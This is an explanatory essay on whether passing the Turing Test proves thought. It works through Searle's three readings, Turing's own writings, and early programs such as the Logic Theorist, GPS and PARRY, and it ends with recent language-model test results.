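# The Strong and Modified Strong Turing Tests: Does Acting Like a Human Thinker Show Human Thought?

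## What are the Weak, Strong and Modified Strong Turing Tests?

In the Turing Test, an interrogator converses by text with a machine and a human and tries to tell which is which. The machine passes if interrogators cannot reliably pick out the human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed the test in 1950, under the name "imitation game", to address the question of whether machines can think. Philosophers argued for decades about what a pass would prove before anyone had seen a machine pass. Language models (neural networks trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce text) now pass in controlled experiments, so the question is no longer hypothetical.

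In *The Turing Test: 55 Years Later* (2009), the philosopher John Searle named three positions in that dispute. Under the Weak Turing Test, a pass proves that the machine has imitated intelligent behaviour. Under the Strong Turing Test, a pass proves that the machine thinks, because thinking is nothing beyond such behaviour. Under the Modified Strong Turing Test, thinking is something inside the machine, and the behaviour proves that it is there. The names can mislead, because the test is the same in all three cases and only the conclusion people draw from it differs.

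### How the test works

In Turing's game, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, an interrogator questions a person and a machine from a separate room, knowing them only as X and Y, and then says which is which. The machine's goal is to make the interrogator answer wrongly, while the person's is to help the interrogator answer correctly. Because the interrogator knows from the start that one player is a machine, passing the test is much harder than fooling someone who suspects nothing.

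Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, moved this arrangement onto a messaging screen. The interrogator sees two chat panels side by side, one connected to a human witness and the other to a machine witness, and starts both conversations. Messages can be at most 300 characters long, and neither witness can see what the other writes. The software delays the machine's replies according to their length, presumably so that speed does not reveal which witness is the machine. After five minutes, or fifteen in a follow-up experiment, the interrogator must choose which witness is the human and cannot answer "both" or "neither".

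Because the choice is forced, interrogators who guess at random will pick the machine as the human about half the time. Jones and Bergen counted a machine as passing if interrogators picked it at a rate not significantly below 50 per cent. Inattentive interrogators could also produce that rate, so the experimenters included ELIZA, a simple rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, as a check. In the five-minute games, interrogators took ELIZA for the human 23 per cent of the time, so they could tell some machines from people. They took GPT-4.5, an OpenAI language model instructed to play an introverted young person, for the human 73 per cent of the time.

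The test also has a two-party version, in which the interrogator talks to a single witness and decides whether it is human. Turing described a similar test in 1952, with a jury instead of one interrogator. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he worried that jurors might always answer "machine" to avoid the embarrassment of being fooled. A juror who always answered "human" would skew the result the other way. The three-party version prevents both habits because exactly one of the two witnesses is human. It also lets the interrogator compare the machine with an actual person instead of a mental picture of how people talk.

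Turing did not specify how long the game should last or how many rounds a machine should play. The familiar figures of five minutes and a 70 per cent chance of correct identification come from his prediction about computers at the end of the twentieth century, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats them as adjustable. The choice of judge is also open. Searle imagines an expert who cannot tell the machine's performance from a competent human's, whereas Jones and Bergen recruited psychology undergraduates and paid online participants. Stricter settings make a pass harder and more impressive, but do not by themselves settle what it proves, which is the question Searle addresses.

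### Three readings of a pass

Searle asks, "How do we interpret a positive result?" He assumes that the test itself is unambiguous and sets aside what Turing intended. He begins the version of the essay in his collected papers, Searle (2008), in *The Turing Test*, by listing three ways to interpret the result. In the 2009 version, he begins with two and adds the third only partway through, to fix a problem with the second.

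Searle's argument depends on a contrast between simulation and duplication. Simulating a process reproduces its outward performance or formal pattern without necessarily producing the process itself, while duplicating it produces another real instance. He finds the same contrast in the word "artificial". An artificial dye is a real dye made in a factory, but artificial cream is not cream.

Under the **Weak Turing Test**, a pass is conclusive proof that the machine has successfully imitated intelligent behaviour. What goes on inside the machine is irrelevant. This reading needs no theory of the mind, and people who think machines could never have minds can accept it as readily as people who think they already do. Searle regards it as trivially right, because if nobody can tell the imitation from the original, the imitation has succeeded.

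On the **Strong Turing Test**, a pass is conclusive proof of thought. This reading rests on logical behaviourism, the view that mental states are nothing more than behaviour and dispositions to behave. A disposition is what a person would do if certain conditions arose. On this view, to say that a woman believes it is raining is to say that she is acting in certain ways, such as putting up an umbrella, or that she would act in certain ways if, for instance, somebody asked her about the weather.

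Psychologists also use the word "behaviourism" for the method of studying psychology through behaviour, which Searle calls methodological behaviourism. A scientist can follow this method and still believe that people have rich inner lives which are hard to study in any other way. Only logical behaviourism is a claim about what the mind is, and only it makes passing the test proof of thought. If the behaviour is the thinking, a machine that produces all of the relevant behaviour thinks in exactly the sense that a human does.

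Searle considers logical behaviourism more or less obviously false. A person can think about where to spend the summer and show no sign of it, and behaviour can occur without the mental state that normally goes with it. The first point is less damaging than he suggests, since a behaviourist can answer that the silent planner would describe her plans if asked. The second is harder to answer. An actor who writhes on stage is not in pain, and the behaviourist has to reply that the actor's wider dispositions are different, because he will get up when the curtain falls. But if everything a system would do counts, the test's five-minute conversation samples very little of it, and even a convinced behaviourist has to infer the rest.

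On the **Modified Strong Turing Test**, inner thought processes are distinct from outward intelligent behaviour, yet a pass is still conclusive proof that the inner processes are present, "once we understand their nature". The mind, on this reading, is something inside the system that causes its behaviour, which fits the ordinary view far better than behaviourism does. But whereas a pass on the Strong reading was conclusive because it left nothing to infer, thought must now be inferred from behaviour. The Modified Strong reading therefore needs some reason to think that nothing except thought could have produced the behaviour.

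Functionalism seems to offer a way to infer a mind from a passed test. It defines a mental state by its causal relations to inputs, other states and behaviour. Pain, for example, would be whatever state is caused by injury and causes a wish for relief, a wince and a cry. A machine with such a state would be in pain, whatever it was made of. But a conversation shows only the questions and answers, not the states that connect them. To make the inference, a functionalist must either find out about those states or hold that they do not matter. Searle attributes the second position to the early functionalists, for whom any mechanism that gave the right outputs for the right inputs literally had cognition.

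Searle rejects both strong readings, mainly because of his Chinese Room argument, a thought experiment about a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules for symbols he does not understand. All three of his readings treat a pass as conclusive proof of something, but one could more cautiously hold that a pass is good evidence of thought, which later findings might outweigh. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science lists a view of this kind, which it calls inductive. On this view, doing well in the game is evidence that a machine can imitate what matters in a thinking person's brain or, in some stronger versions, duplicate it.

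### Two engines with the same output

Searle objects to the Modified Strong reading because two quite different inner mechanisms might cause the same outward behaviour. He compares a petrol engine with an electric one of equal power. The petrol engine turns its drive shaft by burning fuel in its cylinders, and the electric engine turns its shaft by magnetic force. An engineer who measured both at the shaft would get identical readings. These would be an excellent guide to how much work each engine can do, but they would not prove internal combustion, since the electric engine has none. Searle argues that a machine might likewise match the output of a human brain without having any thought processes.

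The comparison is an objection to anyone who believes that thought is a hidden mechanism and claims to establish that mechanism from the output alone. It does not affect the Weak reading, which concerns only the output. Nor does it directly affect the Strong reading, because a behaviourist denies that thought is a hidden mechanism.

How much the comparison proves against that person depends on which feature of the engines corresponds to thought. Searle matches thought to internal combustion, one particular way of producing power. If that is right, a machine can pass the test without having any thought. But both engines are real engines and deliver power, so someone who believes that thinking can come about in many ways will say that thought corresponds to being an engine, and that the electric motor shows only that there is more than one kind. The comparison cannot decide between these two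 views, but on either one it shows that equal output does not prove that the mechanism is the same.

### Presence of cognition and sameness of process

The engines bring out an ambiguity in the Modified Strong reading itself. To say that a pass proves "the presence of the inner thought processes" could mean either of two things:

- **Presence of cognition:** the machine has some real thought processes, of whatever kind.
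- **Sameness of process:** the machine reaches its answers by the process humans use.

Arithmetic gives a simple example of how something could think without thinking as humans do. Anna and Ben both multiply 25 by 16 in their heads. Anna works out 25 × 10 = 250 and 25 × 6 = 150, and adds them to get 400. Ben doubles one number and halves the other, turning 25 × 16 into 50 × 8 and then 100 × 4, which is also 400. Both are thinking, but they use different methods. If all humans multiplied as Anna does, a machine that multiplied as Ben does, and had whatever else real thinking requires, would be thinking about the problem but not in the human way.

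*On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) says that a machine might do something that deserves to be called thinking but differs greatly from what a human does. The paper uses this point to explain why failing the test does not show that a machine cannot think, but the point applies equally to a machine that passes.

If a machine goes through the same process by which humans think, then it thinks too. The claim that a machine uses the human process is therefore stronger than the claim that it thinks, and needs more evidence. Proof that the machine works differently from humans would refute the stronger claim but leave open whether the machine thinks. Whether two processes count as the same can also depend on how finely one describes them. Anna and Ben both replace a hard multiplication with easier ones, and at that level of description they use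 the same method.

Searle does not give the two claims separate names, but his account of cognitive science contains both. He reports an assumption that computers able to pass the test would "duplicate and not merely simulate human cognition", which sounds like the stronger claim. He also reports that after a program performed successfully, researchers still asked whether humans use the same program, and compared human reaction times with the times of the computer's operations to find out. They would have had no reason to ask if passing the test had settled the matter.

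### Three confusions of wording

Searle's summary of the Weak reading includes the sentence "We just want to duplicate intelligent behavior", although he usually links the Weak reading with simulation and the strong readings with duplication. The two uses are consistent because the quoted sentence is about duplicating behaviour, while his usual contrast is about duplicating thought. A machine that types a sensible answer has produced a real sensible answer, so it has fully duplicated the behaviour. The Weak reading does not cover whether the machine has also duplicated the thinking that would lie behind such an answer in a human. In this debate, "duplication" without further explanation normally refers to cognition.

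The word "strong" is more confusing because it appears in three separate terms. The Strong Turing Test is a claim about what passing the test proves, and it rests on behaviourism. Strong AI, which Searle also calls computer functionalism, is the claim that the right program is sufficient for a mind. Strong equivalence is a relation between two systems. Systems are weakly equivalent if they give the same outputs for the same inputs, and strongly equivalent if they also go through corresponding intermediate steps, so that they run the same procedure. Anna and Ben are weakly but not strongly equivalent at multiplication. A person can accept one of these "strong" ideas and reject the others. For example, a behaviourist can accept the Strong Turing Test without caring whether the machine runs a program.

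Other writers use "strong" for a test that is harder to pass. According to *Passed the Turing Test* (2024), the computer scientist John McCarthy and the mathematician Claude Shannon called Turing's own test a "strong criterion" as early as 1956, apparently praising its rigour. *Variations of the Turing Test* (2009) presents a "stronger variant" that covers more aspects of human intelligence than conversation does. *Tests of Machine Intelligence* (2007) lists several more demanding versions, including the Total Turing Test, in which a machine must match human perceptual and motor skills as well as human conversation. These proposals change what a machine has to do to pass, whereas Searle's terms concern what we can conclude if it passes. If a robot passed the Total Turing Test, we could still interpret the result in the same three ways. The robot might have imitated a wider range of human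 behaviour, that behaviour might be all there is to having a mind, or the behaviour might prove that a mind lay behind it.

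## Did Turing himself hold a strong reading?

Searle sets Turing's intentions aside, but he remarks in passing that Turing seems to treat behaviour as a test for something inner. If so, Turing was closer to the Modified Strong reading than to the behaviourism that many philosophers attribute to him. His writings from 1948 to 1952 partly support this. He thought a machine that did well enough in the game should count as thinking, which goes beyond the Weak reading. But he declined to say what thinking is, and the two strong readings differ on that point. He never claimed that a machine that passed would think by the same process as humans, and he sometimes implied that it would not.

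### Replacing the question

Turing (1950) opens *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* with the question "Can machines think?" He decides against defining its terms by ordinary usage, because that would turn the matter into an opinion poll, which he calls absurd. He replaces the question with one "closely related to it", based on a parlour game. In the game, a man pretends to be a woman, and an interrogator has to work out which of two hidden players is the man and which is the woman. The new question is whether the interrogator will be wrong as often when a machine takes the man's place.

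The word "replace" is good evidence for the Strong reading. If thinking were just behaviour of this kind, a question about the game could stand in for a question about thought without loss. Turing later calls the original question "too meaningless to deserve discussion", which sounds like the logical positivists' view at the time that a claim nobody could check had no meaning. But a scientist may also drop a question because it is too vague to work on. Turing concedes that "we cannot altogether abandon the original form of the problem", since people will disagree about whether the substitution is appropriate. A logical behaviourist could have offered an analysis of thinking to settle the disagreement, but Turing offers none.

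Turing's forecast has two parts. The first is that by about the year 2000, a computer able to store some 10⁹ binary digits will do well enough in the game that, after five minutes of questions, average interrogators will wrongly identify it at least 30 per cent of the time. Anyone who holds the Weak reading can accept this, since it concerns performance. The second part is about how people will talk: by then they will be able to speak of machines thinking "without expecting to be contradicted". Gonçalves (2024), in *Turing's Test, a Beautiful Thought Experiment*, reads the second part as a restatement of the first, with the 30 per cent error rate representing a culture in which talk of thinking machines has become ordinary. People might come to talk this way because they had learned something about machines or because the word "thinking" had grown looser. Only the first reason would support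 a strong reading, and Turing does not say which he expects.

Turing does call the game a "criterion for 'thinking'", which goes beyond the Weak reading. IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* reports that he estimated on the radio in 1952 that a machine would need at least 100 years to stand a chance with no questions barred. So the figures in his forecast look more like a milestone on the way to meeting that criterion.

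### The sonnet examination

Geoffrey Jefferson, a neurosurgeon at the University of Manchester, where Turing also worked, argued in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of thoughts and emotions it felt, and know that it had written it. His argument challenges both strong readings, since he would not accept a good sonnet as proof that thoughts and emotions had caused it.

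Turing answers that, in its extreme form, this view implies that the only way to be sure a machine thinks is to be the machine. By the same reasoning, the only way to be sure a man thinks is to be that man. This is solipsism, and each person could believe that he alone thinks. Instead of arguing about this endlessly, people follow the "polite convention that everyone thinks". Turing expects Jefferson to accept the test rather than become a solipsist.

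This is an argument for consistency, and it does not depend on behaviourism. If thinking were simply behaviour, people could observe one another's thinking and would not need a polite convention. The argument also does not establish the Modified Strong reading, because a convention for getting along with other people is not conclusive proof that they think. Jefferson can also credit other people with thought and withhold it from a machine without becoming a solipsist, because he knows that people have brains and bodies like his own and does not have to rely on their conversation alone.

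Turing's other reply is that the game, without the human player, resembles an oral examination, which examiners use to find out whether a candidate really understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion". He imagines an interrogator questioning a machine about its sonnet, which opens by comparing someone to a summer's day. The interrogator asks whether "a spring day" would do as well, and the machine replies that it wouldn't scan. The interrogator then suggests "a winter's day", which would scan, but the machine says nobody wants to be compared to one. When the interrogator objects that Christmas is a winter's day and that Mr Pickwick would not mind the comparison, the machine answers that the phrase means a typical winter's day. Turing doubts that Jefferson would call a machine "an easy contrivance" if it could keep this up.

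This passage comes closest in the 1950 paper to the Modified Strong reading. Examiners use the answers to find out whether the candidate understands, and they choose follow-up questions that a candidate could not answer from memory alone. Such questions rule out a recording of somebody reading a sonnet, but that doesn't show they rule out everything except understanding. Turing also concludes only that most opponents could be persuaded. A behaviourist could accept the whole example and say that understanding a sonnet just is being able to go on answering in this way. Turing does add that he sees some mystery about consciousness, though he thinks nobody has to solve it before answering his question. Logical behaviourism leaves little room for such a mystery.

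### The 1948 report and the broadcasts

Turing had described a simpler imitation game in *Intelligent Machinery*, a 1948 report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The philosopher Diane Proudfoot quotes it at length in *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test*. A weak chess player sits in one room and plays against either another weak player or a "paper machine", a program that a person carries out with pencil and paper. Turing reports that he tried something like this himself, and says the player may find it quite difficult to tell which opponent he is facing. This result is about chess, so it supports only the Weak reading.

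Just before describing the experiment, however, Turing calls intelligence an "emotional concept". He writes that whether we regard something as behaving intelligently depends as much on "our own state of mind and training" as on the thing itself. One person may consider a machine intelligent while another, who has learned the rules of its behaviour, does not. None of Searle's three readings allows for this idea, because in all of them a pass gives information only about the machine.

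In a lecture of about 1951, which Gonçalves quotes, Turing warned that someone teaching a machine could arrange its experiences so that it built itself up into a form intended beforehand. He said this would be "a gross form of cheating", almost as bad as hiding a man inside. The remark counts against the Strong reading, because if only the final behaviour mattered, it is hard to see why the route to it should count as cheating. Yet IEEE Spectrum reports that in 1952 he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks so as to appear more man-like". The two remarks are consistent if he objected to planting the intelligence in advance but not to bluffing in conversation.

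The comment about tricks comes from a radio discussion with Jefferson, the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Richard Braithwaite, *Can automatic calculating machines be said to think?* (1952). There Turing said he did not want to define thinking, and that if he had to, he could probably say only that it was "a sort of buzzing that went on inside my head". He was joking, not offering a theory, but a convinced behaviourist would hardly have placed thinking inside his head.

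### Five interpretations

In his introduction to a 2004 reprint of Turing's paper, the philosopher Jack Copeland lists writers who took the test as a behaviourist or operational definition of intelligence, including the philosopher Ned Block and Turing's biographer Andrew Hodges. (An operational definition fixes a term's meaning by a procedure for testing whether it applies.) Copeland finds no support for this reading in the text. He relies on Turing's 1952 refusal to define thinking and on a passage in which Turing asks whether machines might do something that "ought to be described as thinking" but is very different from what a man does. Such a machine could think and still fail the test, so thinking cannot be defined as passing it.

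Copeland concludes that passing the test is arguably sufficient for thinking but not necessary. He compares it to breathing unaided, which is enough to show that someone is alive, though a person can be alive without doing it. He also thinks Turing was talking about machines in the actual world, whereas a definition would have to hold for every imaginable machine, including one that looked up its replies in an impossibly large table.

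This argument works against a definition of thinking, but it is weaker against the Strong reading, which requires only that passing be sufficient for thinking. A behaviourist could say that thinking covers a far wider range of behaviour than human conversation, and that Turing's unusual machine would show its thinking in some other way. The better objection to the Strong reading is that Turing never states the behaviourist theory it rests on. Copeland's own interpretation is compatible with either strong reading, because it leaves open why passing is sufficient. If the reason is that no machine anyone could build would pass without thinking, his interpretation becomes a Modified Strong reading restricted to real machines.

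The philosopher James Moor interprets the test as a source of inductive evidence of thought. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy similarly interprets Turing as claiming only that passing gives good grounds for supposing that a machine is intelligent. The comparison with an oral examination fits this interpretation well, since an examiner can change her mind about a candidate. The word "criterion" fits it less well because it suggests a standard that settles the question.

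Proudfoot rejects both the behaviourist and the inductive interpretations. Building on the 1948 report, she argues that, for Turing, whether a machine is intelligent depends partly on how people respond to it. This would explain why the game depends on the interrogator's mistakes, and why Turing compares them with mistakes in the game between a man and a woman. If she is right, no fact about intelligence is independent of observers, so a pass can't be evidence of one. A pass would settle whether a machine is intelligent, but thought would be neither the behaviour nor a process behind it, so her interpretation is not one of Searle's three.

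Turing's 1948 wording can be read more modestly. He writes about when we "regard" something as intelligent and when we feel a "temptation to imagine intelligence", and people can be tempted to imagine what is not there. His two observers also disagree about the same machine, so Proudfoot needs a way to decide whose response counts. The later versions of the game provide one, because Turing wanted average interrogators who were not experts on machines. But it is not obvious why someone who knows less about a machine should be a better judge of whether it thinks.

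Gonçalves thinks all of this takes the game too literally. He sees it as a thought experiment that Turing adapted to answer particular critics. The 1950 paper uses four different pairs of players (man and woman, machine and woman, two machines, machine and man) and never fixes the number of interrogators, which would be careless in a plan for a real experiment. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi had dismissed chess as a test because its rules can be specified, which may be why Turing moved to conversation. Jefferson had imagined a real tortoise finding a mechanical one "a disappointing mate", and Gonçalves suggests that this gave Turing the idea to put a real human beside the machine. Turing's friend Robin Gandy remembered him reading parts of the paper aloud with a giggle, and thought Turing had intended it mainly as propaganda.

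The history explains much of the game's odd design, but it is a less convincing reason to think that Turing did not want anyone to play. He wrote that the only really satisfactory support for his forecast would come from waiting until the end of the century and "doing the experiment described". Gonçalves treats this, too, as rhetoric, because it directly follows Turing's admission that he is offering "recitations tending to produce belief". Even if the game is a thought experiment, it invites a conclusion about the machine it imagines, and people can still disagree over whether that machine imitates thought or has it.

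### Would the machine think as people do?

Turing considered the possibility of non-human thinking a "very strong" objection to his game, though one that would not matter if a machine passed. But his own sample exchange shows how a machine could pass while working quite differently from a person. The interrogator asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and after about 30 seconds receives the answer 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later explains that a machine programmed for the game would make mistakes deliberately, so that its accuracy would not reveal that it was a machine. It would therefore produce on purpose an error that a person would make by accident.

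He makes a similar point about the nervous system, which varies continuously, while a digital computer moves between separate states. He accepts that the two must differ but argues that the interrogator could not exploit the difference. His example is a differential analyser, a machine that calculates with continuous quantities and gives slightly inexact results. A digital computer asked for the value of π could imitate it by picking at random from 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with 3.14 the most likely. The replies would look alike, though only the analyser would have calculated π. Elsewhere in the paper he describes a small program he wrote that answered one sixteen-figure number with another, and he defies anyone to learn enough about it from its replies to predict new ones.

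Some of Turing's remarks do lean towards the idea that a thinking machine would use the same process as a person. He writes that to make a machine imitate a person doing a calculation, one has to ask the person how it is done and turn the answer into instructions. He also proposes to simulate a child's mind and educate it until "one would obtain the adult brain". In a radio talk, *Can Digital Computers Think?*, Turing (1951) defended describing digital computers as brains. These remarks concern how to build a thinking machine or what to call it, and in none of them does he claim that passing the test proves a machine uses the human process. The 1950 paper even allows for machines whose builders cannot satisfactorily describe how they work.

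Turing was most explicit in a letter of about June 1951 to the computer scientist Beatrice Worsley, which Gonçalves reproduces. He told her that a large and fast enough computer could in principle calculate samples of the behaviour of any mechanism made of neurons, as long as what we know about a neuron can be described statistically. He doubted that anyone could draw a sharp line between what machines and brains can do. Yet he did not expect anyone to make a man in this way, and wrote that the result would be "another species of the thinking genus".

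## How did passing the test come to mean duplicating human thought?

Turing expected a thinking machine to be a different kind of thinker from a human being. Searle reports that early researchers in cognitive science, the joint study of the mind by psychologists, computer scientists and philosophers, made the stronger assumption that a computer able to pass the test would have duplicated human cognition. He calls this assumption tacit and names nobody who made it, so his account, a chapter in *Parsing the Turing Test* (edited by Epstein, Roberts and Beber, 2009), is hard to check. But several leading researchers of the period wrote down what they thought their programs had shown. They moved from successful performance to mental processes with very little argument, much as Searle says, but they treated whether a program worked the way people do as a further question that needed its own evidence.

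### From behaviour to programs

Searle begins by pointing out that logical behaviourists could not say that people answer questions intelligently because they have thought about them. Functionalists again treated thought as a cause of behaviour, but the early ones did not specify what sort of mechanism it was, and their view became known as "black box functionalism". Searle finds it unsatisfying to explain behaviour by an inner mechanism without saying what that mechanism is.

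Computer science suggested what the mechanism might be. According to computer functionalism, it is a program. Searle remembers textbooks of the time printing the formula "mind is to brain as program is to hardware". Since one program can run on machines built from different parts, the formula implies that a mind could run on a computer as well as on a brain. Searle calls the Modified Strong Turing Test the result of a "marriage" between computer functionalism and the Strong Turing Test. Like the Strong test, the modified test treats a pass as conclusive, and it adds that a pass shows the inner process described by computer functionalism.

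Even if the human mind is a program and a computer passes the test by running a program, it doesn't follow that the computer's program is a mind, still less that it is the human one. Many different programs might produce the same conversation. The conclusion requires a further assumption, either that every program capable of passing is a mind or that only one kind of program could pass.

The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, in *Cohabitation*, tells the same history from the side of psychology and helps explain the appeal of computation. His teacher in the 1960s, the psychologist Donald Hebb, used to show a class two numbers, such as 7 and 2. The students' response depended on whether he had told them, perhaps much earlier, to add or to subtract. Something in their heads must have kept the instruction and applied it. Harnad admits that this does not refute behaviourism, since a behaviourist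 can count the earlier instruction as part of the stimulus. But the example shows that behaviourists had left out any account of how people can do what they do. A program is such an account, and a researcher can run it to see whether it produces the behaviour.

Harnad mentions a second attraction. If mental states were states of a program, they would not depend on the physical details of the machine running it, and many people hoped that this would explain how a mind can exist in a physical world. He thinks the hope was mistaken, but it helps explain why it could seem a small step from saying that a program does what people do to saying that it has the mental states people have.

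### An ambiguous name

Searle thinks the name "artificial intelligence" made it easier to take the step without noticing. "Artificial" is ambiguous, as his examples of dye and cream show, and he finds "intelligence" ambiguous too. When we call Sally more intelligent than Sam, we are saying something about their thinking. But we can also call one book more intelligent than another, or call a pocket calculator intelligent, without supposing that books or calculators think. Searle calls the first kind mental intelligence and the second non-mental.

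Together the two ambiguities allow four meanings of "artificial intelligence", from a real mind made in a laboratory to an imitation of intelligence that never involved a mind. Searle suggests that imitating the mindless kind hardly differs from having it, since whatever successfully imitates a calculator's intelligence has that intelligence. Making a mind still differs from imitating one, but researchers who announced progress in "artificial intelligence" did not have to say which they meant. Searle recalls few people in the field who were eager to draw the distinction, and he suspects that the vagueness helped attract funding. He offers no evidence about funding, but the vagueness is easy to find in the research.

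### Closing the gap between evidence and reality

Searle thinks behaviourism is obviously false, and he attributes its long success to verificationism, the doctrine that a claim has meaning only if observation could in principle confirm it. He sees verificationism as a response to scepticism. We observe other people's behaviour but never their thoughts, so if thoughts are separate from behaviour, it seems we could always be wrong about what other people think, or about whether they think at all. Behaviourists avoid this problem by claiming that thought is nothing more than behaviour, so that anyone who observes the behaviour has observed the thought.

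Searle compares this with idealism, the theory that reality is mental. The eighteenth-century philosopher George Berkeley was responding to an older worry that people know the material world only through their own experiences and cannot check it independently. He answered that the world consists of minds and their ideas. In both cases the philosopher answers the sceptic by denying any difference between the evidence and what it is evidence for.

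This plausibly explains the Strong reading, and it fits Turing's remark that the original question was too meaningless to discuss. It explains the Modified Strong reading less well, because a program, much like a thought, can't be observed during a conversation. Searle extends the diagnosis to functionalists, saying they identify the mind with behaviour and the observable mechanisms that cause it. But a strict verificationist who held that view would ask to inspect the mechanism and would have no reason to accept a conversation instead. Inferring the mechanism from the performance needs a different justification, and the builders of the first reasoning programs gave one.

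### The Logic Theorist

In *Elements of a Theory of Human Problem Solving*, Newell, Shaw and Simon (1958) put forward a theory of human thinking in the form of a program, the Logic Theorist, which searched for proofs in elementary symbolic logic. They gave it the axioms of *Principia Mathematica*, Whitehead and Russell's treatise on the foundations of mathematics, and had it try to prove the first 52 theorems of the second chapter in order. It proved 38 of them, about half in less than a minute each.

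Newell and colleagues then looked for ways in which the program resembled a person. The program stored each theorem it proved for use in later proofs, so the order of the problems mattered. With all the earlier theorems in memory, it proved one theorem in about ten seconds. It failed when they erased those earlier theorems, but succeeded in fifteen minutes when they put just one of them back, as a teacher might give a hint. They maintained that order and hints affect people in the same way, although they were still preparing a detailed comparison with human subjects.

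They considered the most important evidence to be that the program found proofs. They quoted the obvious objection that "similarity of function does not imply similarity of process", which Searle would later make with his two engines. They replied that specifying mechanisms sufficient to produce the behaviour is "strong confirmatory evidence" for a theory, especially when rival theories cannot do the same. The only other method anyone had fully specified was to search through every possibility, which they estimated would take hundreds or even thousands of years to prove theorems that the Logic Theorist proved in minutes.

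So they did infer the process from the performance, because no other process they knew of could produce it. This is the ordinary scientific practice of accepting the best available explanation, and it has little to do with verificationism. "Confirmatory" is also a weaker word than "conclusive". The only known explanation may not be the only possible one, so their reason would no longer hold if someone found another process that could produce the same performance.

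Newell and colleagues also limited their claim about human beings. They claimed only that people and the program carry out similar steps when both are described as processing information. They wrote that they were not comparing computer parts with brain cells, and that they expected many details of the program to have no human counterpart because they had built it to prove theorems and had not fitted it to data about people.

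Newell and colleagues were much quicker to conclude that the Logic Theorist had mental processes at all. Discussing earlier psychologists, they agree that mechanisms can perform "the higher mental processes" and add that they have exhibited mechanisms that can perform some of them. They give no separate argument that a machine performs a mental process when it finds a proof. Searle, by contrast, says that his adding machine passes a Turing Test for arithmetic, but that he knows it does not think about arithmetic because he knows how it was designed. Newell and colleagues also knew exactly how the Logic Theorist was designed, but they concluded that it dissolved the mystery of problem solving by showing that "nothing more need be added".

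### The General Problem Solver and the engineering student

In *GPS, a Program That Simulates Human Thought* (1961), Newell and Simon made a much closer comparison, between the individual steps of a person's reasoning and those of a program. An engineering student worked on a logic problem, which to him was only a puzzle with letters and signs. He had to turn one expression into another using twelve permitted rules. The starting expression amounted to "(R implies not-P) and (not-R implies Q)", and the target to "not (not-Q and P)". The student talked aloud as he worked, and the experimenters transcribed what he said.

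The General Problem Solver, or GPS, tries to solve such a puzzle by comparing the current expression with the target expression and picking a rule that would reduce a difference between them. If the rule doesn't yet apply, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the expression until it does. The computer can print a record of each goal and attempt, called the program's trace.

The student first considered a rule that keeps one side of an "and" and drops the other. He gave it up because he would lose either P or Q, and the target contains both. The GPS trace starts with the same rule. The program tried it to remove the unwanted R, but rejected each result because a letter in the target had disappeared. Both then turned to a rule for combining two "or" expressions that share a term. This required changing "implies" into "or" first, which both did. Both then got stuck because one side now contained not-R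 where the other contained R.

Newell and Simon counted five exceptions to the agreement, some more serious than others. For instance, the student dismissed both ways of dropping a side in a single remark, whereas GPS tried them one after the other. The student also changed "implies" into "or" on both sides, then said he should have done it only on the left. GPS could not look back at a step and judge it a mistake, so it reached the same expression differently, by changing the right-hand side back.

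Newell and Simon were cautious about how much such a fit could prove. They were comparing a program with a short stretch of one student's talk, and it is easier to fit a program to an existing record than to predict a new one. In their 1975 Turing Award lecture, *Computer Science as Empirical Inquiry*, they also said that many ideas for the program's basic mechanisms came from careful analysis of people thinking aloud. The agreement is still worth something because it includes false starts, which a program built only to reach the answer would not need to make. But it supports a claim only about this student on this problem, and only if his remarks were a fair guide to his thinking.

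Another remark in the 1961 paper seems to confirm Searle's suspicions. Newell and Simon observed that other people often carefully distinguish getting a machine to do what humans do from simulating how humans do it, and they wrote that GPS "maximally confuses" the two. They meant that one program served both projects and that each project helped the other, not that success in the first settled the second. If they had thought it did, they would not have needed to compare GPS with the student.

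### PARRY and the psychiatrists

The psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and his group at Stanford came closer to running an actual Turing Test. Their program, PARRY, simulated a paranoid patient in an interview by teletype. Colby and Hilf (1972) describe how it worked in *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews*. PARRY checked each sentence from the interviewer for words and phrases that marked it as malevolent, benevolent or neutral. It then raised or lowered three numbers labelled fear, anger and mistrust, and picked a stored reply to suit their levels. For example, it treated "Does the Mafia know you are here?" as a threat and raised the number for fear.

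For their first trial, described in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation*, Colby, Hilf and colleagues (1971) adapted a proposal by the psychologist Robert Abelson. In 1968 Abelson had suggested an "Extended Turing Test" in which judges try to tell, say, a man from a woman by their answers. The experimenter secretly replaces the man with a program and sees whether the judges still do about equally well. Colby's group instead asked judges to rate how paranoid each interviewee seemed. Eight psychiatrists each interviewed a patient and the program without being told that one interviewee might be a program. Another 33 psychiatrists rated transcripts.

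Of the 41 psychiatrists, 20 rated the patient as more paranoid overall, 15 rated the program as more paranoid, and 6 rated them equal. The experimenters took this near-even split as support for the simulation, but it comes largely from combining the results for two versions of the program. Psychiatrists rated the strong version as more paranoid than the patient in 11 of 17 comparisons, and the weak version as less paranoid in 18 of 24. The experimenters could evidently make the program seem more or less paranoid, which is an achievement, but neither version closely matched the patients.

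The interviews also show how readily a judge attributes a mind to the program. One psychiatrist asked it whether it had been actively trying to avoid the underworld, and it replied, "No one has any power over gangsters." He noticed that this did not follow, and suggested that the patient had become too defensive to answer directly. Earlier versions had given so many irrelevant replies that three clinicians diagnosed brain damage. Colby and colleagues attributed those replies to the program's poor handling of English.

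In the second trial, Colby and Hilf told the judges that one of two transcripts came from a computer and asked them to say which. Of 41 psychiatrists, 21 chose correctly, as did 32 of 67 computer scientists, about what they would have scored by guessing. This was not a pass in Turing's sense, because the judges could not ask their own questions and the psychiatrists who had conducted the interviews did not know they should be looking for a machine. Colby and Hilf admitted that PARRY would fail if expert judges did the interviewing themselves.

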